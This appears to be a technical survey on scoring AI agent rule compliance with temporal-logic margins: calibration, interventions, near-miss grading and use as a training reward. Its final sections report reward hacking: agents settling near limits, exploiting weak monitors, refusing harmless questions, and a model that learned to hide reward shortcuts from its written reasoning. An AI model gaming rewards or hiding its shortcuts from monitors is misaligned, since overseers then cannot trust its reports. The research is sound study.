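*Confidence over Time* tests the calibration of temporal logic scores directly, but on reasoning questions rather than tool use. It converts a robustness score ρ into a probability that the answer is correct, using an S-shaped function of αρ + β, where α and β are fitted to labelled answers. For Qwen3-8B on a causal reasoning test, this probability had an expected calibration error of 0.035, compared with 0.200 for the average probability of the generated words.

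The scores were much worse at ranking runs. In an experiment that varied the number of formulas, the best AUROC was 0.617 and the Brier score was 0.234. Always predicting 50 percent would give a Brier score of 0.25. A score can be well calibrated and still rank poorly. For example, predicting the average violation rate for every run is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish runs with violations from runs without them.

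The calibration did not transfer well to new tasks either. Formulas learned on a general reasoning benchmark had a calibration error of 0.506 on science questions, compared with 0.005 for formulas learned on the science questions themselves. Reusing only the patterns associated with wrong answers reduced the transfer error to 0.176. If a company calibrates margins on refund sessions, the resulting probabilities may therefore not hold for cancellations.

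### Predicting a violation and preventing it

A score that predicts violations well may still not help prevent them. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model that predicted agent failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, even the best setting for each model reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 to about 38 percent and left GLM-4.7's at 70 percent.

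Interventions can rescue failing runs, but they can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if more than 82 percent of runs were failing, and about 89 percent were. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best setting raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. The estimate of d came from very few successful runs, but the predicted direction was correct.

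This formula treats a rescued run and a ruined run as equally important. If a breach is k times as bad as a ruined run, the threshold becomes d/(kr + d). With k = 10 and the same rates, the threshold falls from 82 to 32 percent. For an alarm based on margins, p would be the violation rate among runs that trigger the alarm, and r and d would be measured on those same runs. Calibration therefore helps a company decide whether to intervene, but the company also has to measure the effects of its interventions.

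### Grading near misses by probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades near misses at reactors by how likely they were to lead to core damage. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two measures. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment failures. If equipment was faulty but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

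An event generally counts as a precursor at a probability of one in a million or higher. "Important" precursors start at one in 10,000 and "significant" ones at one in 1,000. Some disturbances have a higher, plant-specific threshold so that routine shutdowns do not count.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from plant operators. Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding with no event report.

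Some events that look alarming fall below the threshold. At one plant, an operator mistakenly disabled one of two systems for removing heat from the reactor while the other was out for maintenance. The operator corrected the mistake after four minutes, and the event was not a precursor.

The grades also show how concentrated the risk is, which a simple count would miss. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average risk of the other 72.

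Agent logs lack most of what this method needs. The NRC has a detailed risk model of each plant, operators must report certain events, and everyone agrees that core damage is the outcome to avoid. A company that replaces its agent's underlying model every few months may not have stable failure rates to put into a risk model like the NRC's.

A simple version is still possible, and it could grade rules that have no useful margin. Suppose 3 percent of refund claims are false and the company fails to recover half of the money it pays on them. The expected loss from paying on an unread order is then 1.5 percent of the refund, or $15.60 for the $1,040 refund in the example run and $0.30 for a $20 refund. This assumes that unread orders have the same share of false claims as other orders, which the company would need to check.

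### Estimating breaches from near misses

Traffic researchers estimate crash rates from conflicts, encounters that come close to a crash. They measure how close each one came with quantities such as the time left before a collision, and use extreme value theory to estimate how often that quantity would reach zero. Niu, Sayed and colleagues describe two basic approaches in *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*. One uses the most severe conflict in each period, and the other uses all conflicts beyond a threshold.

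These estimates are hard to check because crashes are rare. *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (2026) reports an observed rate of 0.571 crashes a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.156 to 1.463. Four crashes in seven years would give these figures. Predictions of 0.2 and 1.4 crashes a year would both fall within this interval, though one is seven times the other.

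The method needs a continuous measure that reaches its limit exactly when the harm occurs, many near misses with the same causes as the crashes, and stable conditions. Agent margins often change in large jumps, and updating the model can change their whole distribution. If a guard blocks every call that would exceed a limit, the log contains no breaches to check the estimate against.

Suppose, as a constructed example, that a company records the busiest minute in each of 1,000 sessions. Rule B allows at most 60 requests a minute, and no session exceeds this. In 50 sessions the peak is above 50, by an average of 2 requests. Extreme value theory often models such excesses with the generalized Pareto distribution, which estimates the probability of a peak more than y requests above 50 as

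0.05 × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. A larger ξ makes very large peaks more likely. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes 0.05 × e^(−y/σ). A breach of the limit corresponds to y = 10. Every row below has an average excess of 2, and the calculation treats request counts as continuous.

| Tail shape ξ | Scale σ | Expected sessions with a margin below 5, out of 1,000 | Expected breaches per 10,000 sessions |
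|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| −0.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| −0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0 |

The four curves predict almost the same number of small margins but very different numbers of breaches. The predicted number of breaches differs by a factor of about 2.6 between the first two rows and about 135 between the first and third. With 50 sessions above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14 when ξ is near zero, which is too large to distinguish these rows reliably. Halving that error would take about four times as many sessions.

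A simpler estimate uses only the fact that none of the 1,000 sessions had a breach. If the sessions are independent, the breach rate is below about 30 per 10,000 sessions with 95 percent confidence. The extrapolation gives lower numbers, but it has to assume that breaches come from the same process as ordinary busy minutes.

That assumption could easily fail for an agent. Suppose that in one session in 500, the agent retries a failed search in a loop and sends hundreds of requests. These loops would add 20 breaches per 10,000 sessions, more than twice the highest estimate in the table. A sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 14 percent chance of containing no such loop, and the margins in the other sessions would not reveal the problem.

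## Using the score as a training reward

In the uses described so far, the monitor measures the agent, warns it or blocks its calls, but doesn't change the underlying model. A trainer can also change the model by using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely.

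### Why a single verdict teaches slowly

*ResT* (2025) notes that most training methods for tool-using models give a single reward, based on the outcome, after all the tool calls. If the refund agent breaks rule D (read each order before refunding it) at step 7 of 12, a final reward of 0 does not show which step was wrong.

When success is rare, a yes-or-no reward often teaches nothing at all. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why. As *SpecRL* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

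advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. If every run in a group gets the same reward, none differs from the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds in 1 percent of its runs will fail every run in about 85 percent of groups of 16.

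A graded reward can rank failed runs by how badly they failed. An agent that refunded one unread order could earn more than an agent that refunded three, so training can reinforce the better runs before any run fully complies.

Once the agent keeps rule A (refunds of at most $2,000) in every run, a yes-or-no reward stops changing the model, but a graded reward would keep pushing the agent towards smaller refunds. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, margins between $60 and $61 produce advantages about as large as margins between $60 and $1,900. Capping the reward, for example by treating every margin above $200 as $200, removes this unwanted pressure once every run has a margin of at least $200.

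### Three places to put the score

A trainer can add the score to the reward in three ways:

- as a final reward, paid once when the run ends;
- as a per-step reward, paid at every step according to the score so far;
- as a difference in potential, paid at every step according to how much the score changed.

For the third, the trainer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

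γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth now. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, where a policy is the agent's way of choosing actions.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) gives a version of the proof for runs that end. It sets γ = 1 and the potential at the end of the run to zero. When we add up the extra rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only −Φ(start) remains. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

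A constructed example shows how the other two methods can change the ranking. The refund agent earns 0.5 for each of two valid refunds if it keeps rule A. The score is the amount left under the cap, divided by $2,000. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With final reward | With per-step reward | With difference in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays both refunds in 12 steps | 1 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0 |
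| Pays only the first refund | 0.5 | 1.05 | 8.00 | −0.5 |
| Pays nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 12.00 | −1 |
| Waits 12 steps, then pays both | 1 | 1.03 | 17.38 | 0 |

Leaving one customer unpaid earns the most under the final reward, but waiting earns the most under the per-step reward, because the agent collects a reward for an untouched budget at every idle step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings, and that even a one-time bonus can change which run earns the most. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) similarly criticises Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward code, because their step-by-step rewards lack the potential form and can change the best policy when the code is wrong.

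Because the extra rewards from a potential cannot change the best policy, they cannot train the agent to follow a rule that the original reward does not depend on. In the example, the agent has a reason to respect the cap only because the task reward depends on it. The potential can help the agent learn this sooner, but a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

Potentials also stop helping when training assigns one reward to a whole run, as GRPO usually does. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that the differences in potential then add up to the score of the finished response, which makes them an ordinary final reward. If the trainer sets the last potential to zero to keep the guarantee, every run from the same prompt receives the same constant. GRPO subtracts that constant, so the potential has no effect. Potentials can help only when the training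 method credits individual steps.

### The agent needs the monitor's memory

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Temporal rules violate this assumption. When the agent refunds order 2, its reward under rule D depends on whether it read the order earlier. If the state contains only the latest message, the agent cannot learn which refunds earn a reward.

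*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual remedy, which is to translate the formula into an automaton and add the automaton's current state to the agent's state. For rule D, the added state records whether the agent has read each order. A margin also requires numbers. For rule B (at most 60 requests a minute), the agent needs the highest rate so far, because the worst minute sets the margin for the rest of the run.

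A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. The version in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failures that the agent cannot undo. The machine changes state according to the labels it receives, so a single labelling error can leave it in the wrong state and distort every later reward.

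A language model agent usually has its earlier steps in its input, so the information is often there already, but the agent may not learn to use it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this with a task whose reward depended on a hidden running count. In a small feasibility test with three random seeds, reward training taught the language model agent the local task but not how to keep the count. It may therefore help if the prompt at every step includes the refund total and a list of the orders the agent has read, both in training and in use.

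### From robustness rewards to subgoals

Robotics researchers encountered both rare rewards and missing memory about a decade ago. Aksaray and colleagues (2016) added a segment of recent history to the robot's state. Li, Vasile and Belta (2017) used the robustness score, computed from the whole run, as a reward. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) shaped rewards with signal temporal logic over a limited window, so the robot received feedback earlier. Venkataraman and colleagues (2020) replaced the stored history with flags for the parts of the rule already satisfied, but this worked only for rules with up to two layers of temporal operators.

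Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, extended this approach to rules with deeper nesting. The difficulty with a rule such as "eventually reach A and eventually reach B" is that it leaves the times open, so there is no obvious next goal to reward. TGPO fills them in:

1. It splits the rule into subgoals to reach and constraints to keep.
2. It proposes a time for each subgoal, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120.
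3. It trains the robot with a reward for closeness to the current subgoal, bonuses for finishing subgoals and the whole task, and a penalty for breaking a constraint. The robustness score enters only at the last step.
4. It uses the critic, a network that learns to predict future reward, to find more promising times.

The researchers removed parts of the method in the simplest of their five simulated environments, a point moving in two dimensions, with ten rules and seven random seeds:

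| Rewards | Memory in the state | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| All | Flags and time | 89.0% |
| Robustness only | Flags and time | 11.7% |
| Robustness and penalty | Flags and time | 46.9% |
| Robustness, penalty and progress bonus | Flags and time | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalty and closeness | Flags and time | 84.6% |
| Robustness, penalty and closeness | Time only | 47.5% |
| Robustness, penalty and closeness | None | 11.4% |

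The last three rows use the same rewards and show how much the memory matters. The first five show that the robustness score alone was a poor training reward, and that rewarding closeness to the next subgoal made the largest difference. That closeness reward is harder to apply to a refund agent, because "read order 2" is a single call with no natural halfway point, while a robot can move gradually closer to a place. It is also a per-step reward rather than a difference in potential, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

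In harder environments, TGPO satisfied 86.5 percent of the rules for a simulated quadrotor and 61.6 percent for a four-legged robot, while most earlier methods stayed below 10 percent. The researchers kept the best of ten attempts per starting point for each earlier method but gave TGPO only one attempt. TGPO does not handle rules with "or" or "always eventually", and the tests used at most five open times.

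Four papers from 2026 address some of these limits. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai build a reward machine with clocks that covers the full logic. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* also aims to cover the full logic. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses the range of margins still possible to give rewards before the run ends. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* trains an agent that cannot see the automaton by having it learn its own representation of progress.

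Bozkurt and colleagues also argue against maximising the average margin, because a policy can reach a high average by keeping the rule by a wide margin in some runs while often breaking it in others. Suppose one refund agent always finishes $60 under its limit, while another finishes $1,000 under in 60 percent of runs and $200 over in the rest. The second agent has the higher average margin, $520, but breaks the rule in 40 percent of its runs. Their method instead maximises the probability of keeping the rule, and allows for robustness by treating the signals as slightly uncertain. Capping the margin at $60 would also help in this example, because the averages would become $60 for the first agent and −$44 for the second.

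### Reward monitors with registers

Adalat and Belardinelli build monitors that give a reward at every step, using propositions with values from 0 to 1. Each monitor keeps running minimums and maximums for the parts of its formula in stored numbers called registers. After each step, it updates the registers and gives a reward equal to the value of the whole formula times a chosen weight.

One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The proposition "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). At 0.1 radians it is 0.52. The formula "always balanced" has a weight of 4, and a second formula about reaching a target position has a weight of 2.

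Several monitors can run together, and their rewards normally add up. But if the agent breaks any safety rule, a fixed breach value replaces the whole sum across monitors from then on. That value can be zero, which may be too high. Some tasks also subtract 1 per step to encourage speed, so an agent receiving no other reward would get −1 per step before the breach and 0 after it. The breach value should be lower than any reward the agent could get by behaving safely.

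To prove that the agent needs no history beyond the current state, the paper defines that state as the environment's state together with the monitor's state. This definition leaves out the register values, on which the reward depends, so the proof has a gap. Anyone adapting the method should give the agent those values too.

The experiments compared three rewards in twelve simulated environments: the hand-written reward that came with each environment (modified for the pole task), a yes-or-no monitor and the graded monitor. Task completion is a separate measure from 0 to 100 percent that the agent never receives.

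| Environment | Hand-written | Yes-or-no | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
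| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban (push a box) | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The graded monitor did better than the yes-or-no monitor in eleven environments, but in six of them the difference was less than 3 percentage points. It clearly beat the hand-written reward only in Mountain Car and Sokoban. The percentages are averages over all of training, so they combine how fast the agent learned with how well it finally performed.

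The Acrobot result overstates the benefit of grading. The yes-or-no monitor rewarded only reaching the target height, with a weight of 10. The graded monitor gave that goal a weight of 50 and added a formula for upward speed. Whoever wrote that formula had to know that speed helps, and a yes-or-no monitor with a speed threshold might also have done better.

Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's claim that the graded monitor always matches or beats the other monitor. Both monitors used yes-or-no propositions there, so the result is not evidence against graded propositions. Adalat and Belardinelli had found distances unhelpful on small grids, because rewarding closeness to the goal can draw the agent towards squares that are near it but surrounded by holes. The same problem could arise with an agent's tool calls if a step that looks like progress leads to a dead end.

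### Fine-tuning a model that calls tools

The experiments above trained robots and simple simulated agents. Elkoussy and Perez trained a language model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a temporal logic score as part of its reward. Their score is the weighted share of rules the model follows, not a robustness margin.

The reward for each finished run had three terms:

- compliance score, with a weight of 0.5;
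- correct answer, with a weight of 0.25, worth 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise;
- similarity to a correct sequence of calls, with a weight of 0.25, based on edit distance.

The training set had 300 examples built from 15 templates, which are procedures such as "call tool A, then choose B or C depending on the result". Most examples needed three to seven calls to artificial arithmetic tools. Training used GRPO with 16 runs per example, or 4,800 runs in total, and changed only small matrices added to the model.

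| Test set | Examples | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates with new values | 83 | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| The same with extra calls added | 100 | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Two templates left out of training | 39 | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| New tool names | 39 | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
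| Full benchmark with longer tasks | 360 | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

These are large gains from a small training set, and they extend to procedures and tool names the model had not seen. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls per run fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model often kept making them without making progress.

The paper's strongest claim about transfer has less evidence. It concerns benchmark tasks that share no structure with the training set, where correct answers rose from 13.3 to 46.7 percent. Only one of the twelve benchmark templates is in this group, and each template has 30 examples, so the number of correct answers rose from 4 to 14.

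The model stayed at 0 percent correct on one benchmark template, which combines nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the reward can't guide the model when it cannot produce even part of the procedure. Grading makes rewards less sparse, but the model can learn from them only if some of its attempts score better than others.

After training, the model did much worse on a simpler template with nested loops. Its accuracy fell from 6 correct answers in 7 to 1 (85.7 to 14.3 percent), and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. The researchers say the original model had passed almost by default, with very short runs that never carried out the loop. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the original compliance score of 0.956, because their rules also check the full order and number of calls. The training may have damaged an ability the model already had, although seven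 examples are too few to be sure.

The experiment cannot show how much the compliance score contributed, because the paper reports no model trained on correct answers alone. The other two reward terms also changed with training, and the rules and the similarity term come from the same correct sequence. Elkoussy and Perez tested only one model and leave open whether the reward would work for larger ones.

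### When verdicts are enough

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) got good results from yes-or-no verdicts. The method uses a gate, a program that checks each tool call against a written policy. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, attempted tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides attacks in the text agents read. Yu then built only 113 training pairs, each matching a successful run that broke no rule with a run on the same task that broke one. Yu cut each bad run just after the forbidden call and trained the model to prefer the good run.

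On tasks held out from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2 to 10.3 percent, and successful attacks fell from 12.4 to 0.5 percent. The share of completed tasks rose slightly overall, from 35.5 to 39.9 percent. But in the only training run with a breakdown of results, the completion rate on travel tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3 percent to zero.

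The comparisons show that the monitor's verdicts mattered. The trained model still broke a rule in 31.9 percent of its runs when the rejected examples were failures without any violation, and in 20.2 percent when they were failures of any kind, about half of which contained a violation. Knowing where the forbidden call occurred may also have helped. In a single training run, cutting the rejected examples at a random point left violations in 16.9 percent of the model's runs, compared with 9.2 percent when they were cut at the forbidden call.

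Verdicts worked here because the original model already produced many passing and failing runs. Yu finds verdicts most informative when an agent can succeed without complying, and when the same action is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden. Rule D meets both conditions, so a refund agent that skips the check in a third of its runs probably needs only a record of where it went wrong, not a graded score.

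### Choices for the trainer

None of the studies in this report trained a language model agent on a robustness margin, so anyone who tries this has to treat each design choice as a guess and decide in advance what evidence would count against it.

| Choice | Sensible starting point | Evidence that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict or graded score | Verdict, if most groups of trial runs contain both kept and broken rules | Most groups have identical rewards, so the model barely changes |
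| Where the score enters | Difference in potential if training credits single steps, otherwise a small final reward | Runs get longer, or the agent does less of its task |
| What the main reward includes | Task success, paid only if the agent keeps the rules | The agent completes more tasks but breaks the rules as often as before |
| How much extra margin is worth | Nothing above a comfortable level | The average margin rises while the share of runs that keep the rule falls |
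| What the agent can see | Every number that the monitor remembers | Adding a missing total to the prompt sharply improves compliance |
| Penalty after a safety breach | Lower than the worst safe outcome | The agent breaks the rule early in runs that are going badly |
| Weights of the rules | Based on the harm that each breach causes | The total score rises while an important rule gets worse |

The trainer should also train a second copy of the model on the same tasks without the score in the reward. If that copy follows the rules equally well on new tasks, the score did not improve rule-following on those tasks.

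## Whether agents learn to game the score

An agent can learn to earn a higher score without behaving as the trainer intended. Training on a score can have at least four effects that look alike in a chart of rising rewards:

- settling near the limit: the agent uses almost all of its allowance, because each extra dollar or request is worth something;
- avoidance: the agent stays out of the situation that a rule governs, so vacuous satisfaction becomes a habit;
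- favouring easy rules: the agent improves on the rules that are cheapest to keep and neglects the others;
- exploiting labelling errors: the agent drifts towards behaviour that the labeller misreads in its favour.

An agent that settles near the limit without breaking the rule isn't gaming the score, because the score accurately reflects what the agent did. With avoidance and easy rules, the monitor computes the score correctly, but the score measures the wrong thing. Labelling errors make the score incorrect.

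A score based on the weighted share of rules kept is especially open to the third effect. Suppose a refund agent keeps each of four equally weighted rules in 70 percent of its runs. After training, it keeps each of three rules in 95 percent of runs, but keeps the fourth, which requires it to read each order before refunding it, in only 55 percent. The average score has risen from 0.70 to 0.85, although the agent now refunds orders without reading them more often.

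### Why a small margin can be the best choice

In a constructed example, an agent gains $1 of value for every dollar it refunds, and its total should not exceed $2,000. It cannot control the total exactly. If it aims to leave a margin of m dollars, the actual total varies around the target with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of $50. Exceeding the limit costs a penalty P. The expected value is

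(2,000 − m) − P × (1 − Φ(m/50)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Widening the margin by a dollar loses $1 of refunds and saves P × φ(m/50)/50 in expected penalties, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The best margin is the one at which the two are equal, so φ(m/50) = 50/P. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for an agent with a smaller error.

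| Penalty | Standard deviation of the error | Best margin | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $102 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | $50 | $148 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | $10 | $35 | 0.03% |

An agent that consistently finishes about $100 under the cap may therefore be doing what it is rewarded for, without any deception. A small margin doesn't necessarily mean danger either, since the agent in the last row has the smallest margin and the fewest breaches. A company that counted every margin below $50 as a near miss would rank that agent the worst of the three.

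Adding the margin to the reward can leave the agent settling near the limit or lead it to avoid refunds altogether, depending on the margin's weight. If each dollar of margin pays $0.50, the best margin in the second row rises only from $148 to $159. If each dollar pays more than $1, leaving money unspent is worth more than refunding it, so the agent does best by refunding nothing.

An imperfect monitor lowers the agent's expected penalty. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn rewards for a mission and lose some when a monitor detects a violation. Training favours violations whenever they earn more reward on average after penalties. In the refund example, a monitor that detects one breach in ten turns a penalty of 10,000 into an expected 1,000. The agent's best margin falls to $102, and it exceeds the limit in 2.1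 percent of sessions. The monitor would record breaches in only 0.2 percent of sessions, close to the 0.15 percent that a perfect monitor would record with the full penalty. The company's log would therefore look almost normal, although the true breach rate would be over 13 times the rate with a perfect monitor. This calculation assumes that the monitor misses breaches at random. Baum argues that more training can also make an agent better at avoiding detection, which would widen the gap between the true and recorded rates.

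### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the trainer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward cannot lower the expected true reward.

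Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. If this proxy scores one set above another, the gap is at least 1, and the kitchen it leaves out is worth only 1, so the higher-scoring set is never worth less to the owner.

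That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only 60 percent of the time, earns an average of 0.6 from both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is an average, so small changes in probability can give up a little of what one reward measures to gain a little of what the other measures. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

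By contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically. Language model agents normally sample their outputs, so the stricter result applies to them. A temporal logic score would have to rank every possible refund agent just as the company would, and a short list of rules is unlikely to do that.

The theorem's most important limit is that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem also counts a proxy as hackable when an excellent policy scores badly on it, which is seldom a practical problem. It covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so it applies to a temporal score only after someone adds the monitor's memory to the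 state. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the trained agent before using it.

### Evidence from neighbouring settings

None of the evidence comes from a language model agent trained on the margins of its tool calls. *STeP* (2026) is similar in that it uses the full margin semantics with a vision-language model. The model turns an instruction into signal temporal logic subtasks, and a conventional motion planner carries them out, monitors them and replans. But *STeP* does not train the model on the margin, so the model has no opportunity to learn to game the score.

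Agents settle near a limit most predictably in constrained reinforcement learning, where the trainer sets a maximum average cost, such as the number of collisions per run. A common method penalizes the agent for each unit of cost, raising the penalty while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average falls below. Once the agent reaches the limit, it has no reason to become more cautious if doing so would reduce its reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained simulated robots this way in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the average cost generally ended close to the limit.

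Such a limit applies to the average, so it is a poor substitute for a rule about every run. If a refund agent learned to keep its average total at $2,000, with the same $50 error as before, it would exceed the cap in half of its sessions. A trainer who cares about individual sessions has to limit the probability of a breach instead.

Language models can exploit process rewards, which score individual steps of reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if such a reward favours steps that look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when training on reasoning problems added up the step rewards, the model produced more thinking steps and fewer that attempted a solution, because thinking steps received higher rewards. In another case, the trainer subtracted an average in a way that penalised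 answers with many steps, and the model learned to write a single enormous step. In a third, the model gave irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all.

To prevent gaming, the paper credits steps by a minimum instead of a sum. The ordinary margin for an "always" rule already takes a minimum, so an agent cannot raise it by adding steps that easily satisfy the rule, though it could raise an average margin that way. Late payments increase the average room under the cap, so training on that average could teach an agent to make customers wait.

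**Partial credit.** Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much a reward checks. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A much larger model then judged whether each output was a case of reward hacking. The results for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, were:

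| Reward | Hacking on clear questions | Hacking when ambiguous questions were included |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Form, answer keywords and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% |

With the reward based on form, the model learned to avoid harmless questions by refusing them. Checking the answer greatly reduced these refusals. Adding the evidence check made hacking more common again, because a model could earn the extra credit by naming objects without relying on the image. More detail in a reward therefore helps only if the labeller is reliable. The difference is about 2 percentage points on clear questions and 6 on ambiguous ones, where the labeller presumably makes more mistakes.

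Larger models hacked less. At 32 billion parameters, the hacking rates on clear questions were 18.3 percent with the first reward and 11.9 percent with the second. But training with the first reward made the larger model's answers worse in 54.9 percent of comparisons.

Yao and colleagues also report that replacing the keyword check with a language model's judgement reduced hacking on questions about charts. In that experiment, they used the same model as the judge in both training and evaluation, so any error it made in both roles would have gone unnoticed.

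Hacking rates also depended on the training method. Under an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point for anything else, the rates were 48 to 53 percent with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO, a related method. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards when it normalises them within each group. This would not protect a reward based on margins, where the same normalisation can magnify trivial differences.

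Partial credit can influence behaviour even without further training. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earns points.

**Training on written reasoning.** Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, wording about shortcuts to a higher reward became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process,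 the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the ones the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the ones it did mention fell by only about 10 percent. Most of the drop in wording about shortcuts must then have other causes, such as shorter discussions of the same shortcuts or less discussion of shortcuts the model considered and rejected. Anyone who judged progress by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

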